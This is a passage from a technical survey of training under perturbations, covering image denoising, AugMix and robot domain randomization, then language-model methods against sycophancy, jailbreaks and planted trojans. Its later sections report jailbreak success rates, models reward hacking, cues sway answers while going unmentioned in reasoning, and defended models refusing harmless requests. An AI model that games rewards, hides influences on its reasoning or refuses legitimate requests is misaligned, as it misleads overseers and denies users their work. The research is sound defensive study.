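| Training level | Test level 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
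|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 |
| 30 | 34 | 76 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 50 | 19 | 42 | 68 | 87 | 95 |

Training on weak noise covers strong noise much better than training on strong noise covers weak noise. Nearly every patch is hard when the noise is strong, and Δ stays close to its maximum of √d, whereas under weak noise flat patches are still hard but busy ones are easy. This is the opposite of the usual advice for ordinary networks, where too little training noise tends to do more harm than too much. However, the counts come from small training patches, while the tests use whole images, whose contrast probably varies less, so the true overlap may be smaller.

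The denoising results match the prediction. Saied and Fleuret trained each network at a single noise level of 10, 25 or 50 and tested it over a wide range. Ordinary versions of DnCNN, a convolutional denoiser, and SwinIR, a transformer, did well only near their training level. The wrapped versions were much more stable, including a SwinIR trained at 10 and tested at 90.

At the training noise level, the wrapper made little difference. On one standard test set, the peak signal-to-noise ratio of DnCNN fell from 34.92 to 34.77 dB at noise level 10 and rose from 27.17 to 27.22 dB at noise level 50. The wrapped networks used a different learning-rate schedule, and for DnCNN a different loss as well, so the wrapper may not have caused these small differences.

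The largest gain came from using a denoiser repeatedly to fill in missing pixels. Both versions of SwinIR learned from pairs of noisy images at noise level 10. The procedure then started from images with 90% of the pixels missing and noise about 25 times as strong as in training. The wrapped network reached 23.87 dB and produced recognisable pictures, while the ordinary one reached 6.08 dB, hardly better than leaving the missing pixels black.

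Saied and Fleuret also tried to teach the rule by augmentation, multiplying each training pair by a random factor between 0 and 1 and adding a random brightness. This improved the ordinary SwinIR but left it less stable than the wrapped one. The comparison is not entirely fair to augmentation, because a factor below 1 shrinks the noise along with the image, so a network trained at level 10 was never trained on noise stronger than 10. Factors above 1 would have covered the stronger test noise. A second control, trained on all noise levels from 0 to 55, also came closer to the wrapped network but was still less stable.

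The wrapper extends a denoiser only to inputs related by the symmetry it encodes. Shot noise, for example, does not grow in proportion to brightness, so multiplying a dim photograph by nine does not give a realistic photograph of a brighter scene. On real smartphone photographs, with training and test images from the same collection, the ordinary SwinIR reached 39.27 dB and the wrapped one 39.26, so the constraint did almost no harm. A trainer who expects a new camera or much darker scenes would still need examples of the noise they produce.

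## Combining perturbations and widening them during training

Inputs to a deployed model often have several perturbations at once. For example, a photo of a parcel may be tilted, blurred and grainy. The trainer can mix perturbation types, applying one to each training example, or compose them, applying several to the same example.

### Mixing and composing

Suppose the perturbation types are tilt, dim light, blur, grain and compression. If each training image either stays clean or gets one of the five, with all six options equally likely, the density-ratio bound limits the loss on each type to six times the average training loss. But no training image is both blurred and grainy, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for images that are both.

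Applying all five perturbations to every image trains the model on the full combination but never on clean images or single perturbations. A compromise is to apply each type independently with probability p. The table gives the resulting shares of training images.

| p | Clean | One particular type alone | One particular pair | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
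| 0.8 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.51% | 33% |

If each of five perturbations is applied independently with probability 0.5, all 32 combinations are equally common, but only 3% of the images are clean. To avoid the specialisation that Kireev and colleagues found, the trainer can leave a fixed share of images clean and combine perturbations on the rest.

The order in which perturbations are applied also matters. A blur that averages nine pixels cuts independent noise to a third of its strength, while noise added after the blur keeps its full strength. In a camera, the lens blurs the picture before the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last, so training should follow that order. Perturbations that each leave a digit readable may make it unreadable when combined, so the trainer should look at some of the harshest combinations before keeping the original labels.

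### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, compose simple image operations and then blend the results with the original. For each training image x, the procedure is:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of brightness levels, each at a random severity.
2. Apply each chain to x and average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1. Call the result x_aug.
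3. Draw m uniformly between 0 and 1 and form m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
4. Repeat the steps to get another altered version, and train on the loss below.

loss = L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the original image and its two altered versions. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The labelled loss uses only the clean image, so AugMix doesn't need a separate share of clean examples.

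Applying three operations in a row may make an image hard to recognise, but blending limits the damage because, on average, half of the final image comes directly from the original. The table shows how much each part of the method contributes, measured by the percentage error of a Wide ResNet on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
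| One random chain with penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains with penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10, random chains alone accounted for ten of the sixteen points of improvement. Adding more blending with Mixup, which averages pairs of different training images, raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues divided the error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network. AugMix lowered the average of these ratios for a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The ratio fell most for contrast (79% to 58%) and motion blur (84% to 66%).

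AugMix excludes contrast changes, noise and blur from its operations to keep the test corruptions out of training. But averaging an image with shifted copies of itself, as AugMix can do, looks much like motion blur and also reduces contrast. The training images were therefore less distinct from the test corruptions than the list of operations suggests. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that some augmentation methods worked partly because they resembled the test corruptions.

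Later methods modified the blending. AugMax (2021) searches for the most damaging blending weights, and PixMix (2022) blends in fractals and other structured patterns. AugMix is still a common baseline, and Wiemann and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments.

### Domain randomization

A robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, often trains in a simulator because practice on hardware is slow and risky. The simulator's masses, friction and delays never match reality exactly. Domain randomization draws these settings, written ξ, at random for each practice run, or episode. It seeks the policy π with the highest average return:

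maximise over π:  E_(ξ∼Q) [ V_ξ(π) ]

where V_ξ(π) is the total reward that π can expect under the settings ξ. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction.

Many projects still set fixed ranges by hand. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains robots for kitchen tasks, draws object masses uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5 kg and shifts the camera by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Varying several settings at once seems to help. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the highest success rates, in simulation and on real robots, when background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position all varied together. Varying camera position and table height helped most.

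Physical constraints between settings can distort the distribution. A common simulator tool draws static and dynamic friction independently, then lowers the dynamic value to match the static one whenever it is higher. If both have the same range, the two values are equal in half of all episodes. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) changed the sampling to spread the values more evenly. The paper also found no clear benefit on the real robot from randomizing how strongly its motors respond.

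### Cautious policies and memory

Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a wheeled robot must be able to stop within one metre. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g gravity. It could travel at up to 3.4 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.6. A policy that has to be safe for every μ down to 0.3 can go no faster than 2.4 m/s, and extending the range to 0.1 lowers this to 1.4 m/s, even if the real floor is never that slippery.

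Memory can reduce this drawback. A policy that remembers its recent actions and their effects can brake gently, estimate the friction and then speed up. This works only if the friction stays the same long enough for the estimate to be useful, which is a reason to draw physical settings once per episode. The policy should ignore visual settings, so they can be redrawn more often. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* found that redrawing the background and camera position for every frame raised real-world success by roughly 3–8% compared with redrawing them once per episode.

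### Automatic domain randomization

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts with a single environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced it at OpenAI. Each setting has a uniform distribution between a lower and an upper end, and both ends start at a value calibrated to the real robot. ADR then repeats these steps:

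1. Choose one setting and one end of its range at random. Fix the setting at that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
3. Once enough results for that end have accumulated, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, move the end inwards.

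Between these tests, the policy trains on episodes with every setting drawn from its range. ADR tests one end of one range at a time, so it may widen the ranges to include very heavy objects and very slippery ones without often testing an object that is both.

The main comparison used a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. The table gives the average number of successes, with ten real trials per policy.

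| Training | Time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run at larger scale | – | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training time, the ADR policy did slightly worse in simulation than the policy trained on manual ranges, but five times as well on the real hand. Its ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the manual ones, on geometric average. However, an earlier policy trained on the manual ranges had averaged 18.8 successes on its original hardware, and only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it on the modified hand. The experiment therefore compares ADR with manual ranges that nobody had retuned for the new hardware. The longest ADR run also used more computing power, so wider ranges alone do not explain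 its higher score.

On the Rubik's cube, policies trained for two weeks averaged 1.8 successful moves with manual ranges and 3.8 with ADR. After months of training, the best policy, using face angles from sensors inside the cube, averaged 26.8 moves. In two of ten trials, it completed the full sequence of 43 moves, which is equivalent to solving a well-scrambled cube. With cameras alone, the average was 12.8 moves and no trial completed the sequence.

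To test whether the gradual widening mattered, Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had reached. All of them learned more slowly than the policy trained with ADR, and those with the widest ranges learned slowest. A distribution that is too hard at the start of training can be useful later, as with the warm-up for weight noise.

The policy also used its memory to adapt. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and wiping its memory partway through slowed it down again. A small network predicted from the policy's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 50–60% for the cube's mass.

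### Widening by entropy

ADR spends many episodes at the ends of its ranges. DORAEMON, which Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, propose, needs no separate tests. The trainer defines what counts as success and chooses a minimum success rate α. After each round of training, DORAEMON solves

maximise over Q_new:  entropy of Q_new
subject to:  success rate under Q_new ≥ α,  KL(Q_new ‖ Q_old) ≤ ε

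Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a uniform one it is the logarithm of the width. The limit ε on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps each change small. DORAEMON estimates the success rate from the K episodes it has just trained on, using a density ratio:

estimated success rate = (1/K) Σ_k [ q_new(ξ_k) / q_old(ξ_k) ] · s_k

where s_k is 1 if episode k succeeded and 0 otherwise. Suppose four episodes used boxes of increasing mass, and only the heaviest failed. A candidate that halves the density of the two light boxes and raises that of the heavy ones by half has an estimated success rate of (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/4 = 62.5%, compared with 75% before. With α = 0.5, which Tiboni and colleagues use throughout, the change is allowed. If the success rate is already below α, DORAEMON first looks for the nearby distribution with the highest success rate, which usually means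 narrowing the ranges.

A low α lets training include impossible settings. In one example, a cart with limited power has to balance on a slope. If it can balance on slopes of up to 30 degrees, a uniform distribution could widen to 60 degrees either way before the success rate fell to one half. The policy still learned to balance on all the feasible slopes. On two of the six simulated benchmark tasks, however, performance fell late in training, probably because some settings were too hard.

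In the real-world test, a robot arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Training randomized 17 settings. The table gives success rates in per cent and the average final distance from the target over 30 real attempts. LSDR is an earlier method that adjusts a Gaussian training distribution so that the policy does well over a given reference range.

| Training | Simulation, full range | Real robot | Real distance (cm) |
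|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.1 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| Fixed, full range | 0.02 | 0 | 23.3 |
| LSDR | 37.8 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| ADR | 30.5 | 26.7 | 4.2 |
| DORAEMON | 66.6 | 60.0 | 2.7 |

None of the ten policies trained on fixed wide ranges learned any useful behaviour, which was worse than training with no randomization. DORAEMON had 18 successes, LSDR 14 and ADR 8. DORAEMON's lead over ADR is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over LSDR could be. ADR had far less training here than at OpenAI, so its comparison with DORAEMON mainly shows that DORAEMON makes better use of a limited number of episodes.

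*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler schedule, widening all perturbation ranges together once the policy reaches a set success rate. It reports that large ranges make training diverge.

### How wide the range should be in theory

ADR and DORAEMON widen the distribution as far as the policy can cope, whether or not the real robot needs it. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, instead tie the width to what the engineer knows. In their setting, the next state depends linearly on the current state and the control, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. The engineer estimates the system's unknown parameters from N experiments and designs a controller that minimises the average cost over a distribution centred on the estimate. If N is large and the distribution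 narrow, the excess cost over the best possible controller is at most

8 · tr(HF⁻¹)/N + 2 · tr(VH)

plus smaller terms, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. F measures the information from one experiment, H how steeply the cost rises with errors in the parameters, and V is the covariance of the training distribution. The 1/N term comes from estimation error. The term with V stays the same however much data arrives, unless the engineer narrows the distribution. To match the best achievable 1/N rate, the width has to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many experiments should halve the range.

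The bound is smallest when V is zero, which means treating the estimate as exact. The case for randomization is strongest when data is scarce. In one of their examples, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control, but the engineer estimates 1.01. The best controller for that estimate subtracts 0.0424 times the state, so the true state still grows by a factor of 1.0076 at each step, without limit. Randomizing the factor up to 1.06 would rule out this controller, because its cost is infinite on part of the range, which makes its average cost infinite.

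In simulations by Fujinami and colleagues, randomization also stabilised systems with fewer experiments than treating the estimate as exact did. They could prove this advantage only for robust control, which minimises the largest excess cost over a confidence region, and only under an extra condition. Their bound for robust control is also looser when data is plentiful.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

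When recordings from the real robot exist, the trainer can fit the distribution to them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses methods that choose a Gaussian over simulator settings to make the recorded movements as likely as possible. The paper proves that, with enough data, the fitted distribution narrows to the robot's true settings, assuming that some setting of the simulator reproduces the robot exactly and that the data can identify it. It also cites experiments in which policies trained with one such method, DROPO, transferred better than policies trained with uniform ranges.

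The fitted width describes how much the settings seem to vary between recorded movements, so it is not a confidence interval. If a robot's mass never changes, the fitted width could be near zero even if the estimated mass is wrong. With few recordings, it is safer to add the uncertainty of the estimate to the fitted width.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with fixed training ranges. They used a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length in place of a real robot. They varied the number of measurement runs and the width of the training range, with ten training runs for each of 25 combinations. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

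Without measurements, training at the initial guess gave a return of −771, and training with mass and length drawn from the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749. Training at an estimate from ten measurement runs, with no randomization, gave −344. When any measurements were available, even a range of 20% either side of the estimate lowered the return by 18 to 35, and a range of 50% lowered it by 165 to 198. With a larger initial error and no measurements, a wide range did help.

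Covering the true settings was therefore not enough. The policies apparently had no memory of earlier steps, so they could not work out which pendulum they were controlling. Training time was also the same for every width. A policy with memory and a widening range might have lost much less. No study here compares fixed, widening and fitted distributions on the same real robot, so it is unclear how these methods rank when each has a suitable policy and enough training.

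Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring what can be measured and randomizing the rest, but they caution that their simulator had the right equations. Real robots have loose gears, delays and contacts that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Applying random forces during training can prepare a policy for some of these effects. Rizvi and Tomar cite a study by Valassakis and colleagues in which this simple method was competitive with adapting the policy during use. Akkaya and colleagues also added disturbances generated by random networks to cover physical effects missing from their simulator.

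## Choosing perturbations for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Swapping or dropping a single token can change the meaning completely, so text has no equivalent of adding a little grain to a photograph. For example, removing "not" from "Which of these mushrooms is not poisonous?" changes the correct answer. Trainers therefore either change the text in ways that preserve the answer or apply the perturbation after the model has converted the text to numbers.

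| Place | Training perturbation | Test perturbation it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewordings and irrelevant context, such as the user's opinion | Similar text from real users and attackers |
| Embeddings | Small changes to the vector for each token | Attacks that add or replace tokens |
| Hidden activations | Changes to the output of one layer | Failures that nobody has found yet |
| Weights | Changes of the size that fine-tuning causes | Later fine-tuning on another task |

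Prompts are the only case where the training and test perturbations are clearly of the same kind. When an attacker adds a sentence to a prompt, no small change to the existing embeddings can produce the same input, so the density-ratio bound gives no guarantee.

### Consistency training

Consistency training treats irrelevant context as a known invariance, like rotation for images. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, and to jailbreaks, where text wrapped around a harmful request gets the model to answer when it would otherwise refuse.

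Their first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues:

1. Let the current model answer a clean prompt.
2. Add irrelevant text to the prompt to make a wrapped version.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the answer from step 1 to the wrapped prompt.

Nobody has to write the target answers, and they match the model's current ability. When Irpan and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT.

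The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), matches hidden activations instead of answers. It minimises

average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before this training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

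In the sycophancy experiments, the wrapped prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the suggested answer. DPO, a standard preference-training method, here trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
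|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

BCT helped all five models and changed their accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by less than two points. DPO was best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

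For jailbreaks, they trained only on harmful requests that the model refused in their clean form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. This guarantees that the target answers are refusals. It also selects the most damaging wrappers, a little like training on the worst of several random draws. The test included both familiar and new types of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of requests the model answered on two sets of harmless requests chosen to look harmful.

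| Model | Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| | ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| | ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, probably because every wrapped prompt in training led to a refusal, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it saw a wrapper. The remedy is to also wrap harmless requests and train on their normal answers. Irpan and colleagues left out such data to compare the methods in isolation, and expect adding it to reduce unnecessary refusals.

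### Faults that consistency training can preserve

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on clean prompts, including its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. BCT and ACT lowered the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points, but raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points. The increase under BCT is uncertain, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs.

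Africa and Mani explain the conflict with the earlier results by saying that their models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers were often sycophantic too. This may not be the full explanation, because the clean prompt in their printed example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with. The effect also depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning, but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned versions.

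BCT can also make the influence of irrelevant text harder to notice in a model's reasoning. It trains the model to reproduce the whole clean answer, which discourages any mention of the irrelevant text, even when that text still influences the model. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that, after BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned a misleading cue less often in cases where it had changed their answer.

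Their alternative trains only the rate at which the model follows the cue. Let p be the fraction of sampled answers to the wrapped prompt that follow the cue, and p₀ the fraction of answers to the clean prompt that happen to agree with it. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other earns 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the cue.

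Imran and colleagues trained on one type of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested on five others. Rate matching reduced the influence of the new cues in both Llama and GPT-OSS. BCT reduced their influence in Llama, but not on average in GPT-OSS, where it increased the influence of the only cue that spanned several turns of conversation. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, though mentions of the training cue became less frequent in GPT-OSS. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but sampled 256 answers for each.

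None of these studies compares randomly chosen wrappers with wrappers optimised against the model. For known cues, such as a user's opinion, a varied random selection of wrappers is a sensible start. An attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until it works will produce prompts closer to the worst case than a random selection would.

### Optimised changes to embeddings

Searching for the most damaging words during training is slow, because the number of possible prompts is enormous and the search can't simply follow a gradient from one token to another. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues search over embeddings instead. They let the vector for each token in a prompt move by at most ε, which they set to 5–10% of the average embedding length. The changed vectors usually don't correspond to any real word.

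For each harmful request, ten gradient steps find a change δ to the prompt that makes a harmful answer ŷ more likely. Training then makes ŷ less likely and a refusal y more likely on the changed prompt. An earlier method that searched over tokens needed about 128 times as many passes through the model for each adversarial prompt.

They tested two versions. CAT adds ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. CAPO needs no such data, because its loss limits how far the model moves from the original:

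minimise (h − 1/(2β))²
where h = log [ f(y|x+δ) / f₀(y|x) ] − log [ f(ŷ|x+δ) / f₀(ŷ|x) ]

Here f is the model in training and f₀ is the original model, which receives the unchanged prompt. h measures the increase in the log odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer. At β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.1 the target multiplies them by about 148. A smaller β or a larger ε made models more robust but reduced their general ability.

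The table gives the percentage of successful attacks. All three attacks use real text, which the models never saw in perturbed form during training.

| Model | Training | Optimised suffix | Evolved jailbreak | Jailbreak by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Before | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | Before | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
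| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Before | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |

Robustness to small changes in embeddings therefore carried over to attacks with real words, though more to some than to others. CAT gave Phi-3-mini no protection against jailbreaks written by another model. Each figure comes from only 40 harmful requests, so a result of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to about 7.5%.

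Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed this correlation from just four models.

They found that the adversarially trained models tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, but to answer the same requests when phrased politely, whether the requests were harmful or harmless. Small embedding perturbations did not cover this change in phrasing, so a trainer who uses them still needs to vary the wording of the prompts.

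### Giving hard prompts more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep these attacks but change how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss over the training prompts with

min over λ ≥ 0 of  λr + (λ + κ) · log E[ exp( L/(λ + κ) ) ]

The radius r limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the reweighted data from the original data, and κ is a constant that stabilises the calculation. The second term is the soft maximum of the losses, with t = 1/(λ + κ). Each prompt gets a weight proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)), where L is its loss. Suppose three prompts have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. The fourth gets 29% of the weight at λ + κ = 10 and 71% at λ + κ = 1. With r = 0.1, its weight cannot exceed about 46%.

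The table compares training without WARDEN to training with the version of WARDEN that solves for λ at every step. Attack success is the average over four types of attack, including plain harmful requests.

| Model and method | Attack success, without | With | Harmless answered, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
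| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

WARDEN lowered attack success in most cases, including on Zephyr, but Zephyr then refused more than half of the harmless requests. On Llama-3, a version that learned λ gradually stopped every attack in the test, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

The largest gain, for CAPO on Mistral, may also reflect a weak baseline. In the original CAPO experiments, optimised suffixes succeeded against Mistral 20% of the time and evolved jailbreaks never did. When Zhang and colleagues retrained CAPO, the rates were 55% and 25%, and adding WARDEN lowered them to 27.5% and 15%. The model versions and attack settings may differ, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

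The strength of the reweighting also needs tuning. On Mistral with CAPO, a radius near 0.1 worked best, and holding λ fixed at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, which is worse than with no reweighting. Like CVaR, WARDEN cannot fill gaps in coverage.

### Random and optimised changes to hidden activations

Few studies have directly compared random and optimised perturbations of language models. The main one is *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024). Latent adversarial training trains a model on worst-case perturbations to the activations of a hidden layer. Later layers represent more abstract concepts, so perturbing them may trigger failures that are hard to find by searching over inputs. The method aims to prevent such failures, not to stop an attacker who can alter activations.

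To test this, Casper and colleagues first planted trojans in their models. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a model produce a particular wrong output when the input contains a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with one of three perturbations: adversarial changes to the input or embeddings, adversarial changes to a hidden layer, or random changes to the hidden layer with the same size limits.

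For image classification, adversarial changes to the hidden layer gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, both to new attacks and to trojans. For a text classifier, these changes beat the other two methods only where clean and robust performance were roughly balanced, and the gain over embedding attacks was about 1%. For text generation with Llama-2-7B, they removed trojans better than embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on the other, even though the trojans were the same in both.

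These results favour optimised perturbations over random ones of equal size, but comparing them at equal size puts random noise at a disadvantage. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 activations per token has 81,920 activations in a layer, so in a linear model a worst-case perturbation would change the output about √81,920 ≈ 286 times as much as a random one of the same size. Casper and colleagues tried several sizes, but random noise might have to be much larger to be useful.

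Robust training can also make new failures worse. Training an image network against small pixel changes usually made it less robust to 18 other types of attack. In some runs with Llama-2, all three kinds of perturbation, including random ones, strengthened the trojans, even though the training data contained no triggers. A model that becomes more robust to the perturbations in training may therefore become less safe in other respects.

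The embedding experiments did not compare optimised perturbations with random noise. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO without any perturbation, and robustness did not improve. So the perturbations were necessary, but they may not have needed to be optimised. A single gradient step gave about as much robustness as ten, which suggests that at least a thorough search is unnecessary. The WARDEN experiments also include only optimised attacks.

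### Preparing for later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can undo its earlier training, even if the new data are harmless. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse fewer of them after fine-tuning on school mathematics. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) treats this later fine-tuning as the test perturbation. Since the trainer may not know the later task, the paper's method prepares the model for any change that keeps its responses reasonably similar.

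Write π for the model's distribution over responses, π′ for the distribution after fine-tuning, and R for the reward of a response. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), solves

maximise over π:  [ min over π′ of E_π′(R) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
subject to:  average KL(π′ ‖ π) ≤ ρ

where π_ref is the model before this training. The inner minimum has a solution that needs only responses from π. For a fixed λ, which depends on ρ, it amounts to replacing the average reward with

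−λ · log E_π[ exp(−R/λ) ]

This gives low-reward responses extra weight. Suppose model A always earns a reward of 0.9, while model B earns 1 on 95% of its responses and 0 on the rest. B's average is higher, at 0.95. At λ = 2 the robust value of B is 0.94, still above A's 0.9, but at λ = 0.2 it falls to 0.57. B is riskier because it already produces some bad responses, and a small shift in its distribution can make them much more common. Fine-tuning that raised their share from 5% to 30% would move the distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.32.

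FRPO never perturbs the weights during training, and it learns only from the responses it samples. If a model gives a bad response 5% of the time, eight samples will include no bad response about two-thirds of the time.

When λ is large, its best value is approximately the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). In the safety experiments, the standard deviation was about 0.07 and the divergence from fine-tuning was typically 0.02 to 0.3 per token, so the formula gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35. A λ of 0.2 worked best. However, the derivation limits the divergence over a whole response, which is far larger than the divergence per token when responses are long, so the formula is only a rule of thumb.

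Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method that FRPO modifies. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models still refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and learned the new task about as well. After the mathematics training, the two Mistral models solved 56.2% and 55.5% of the problems.

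A second experiment tested whether a model keeps its mathematical ability when trained on code. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on a programming test.

| First training | MATH500 before code training | MATH500 after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
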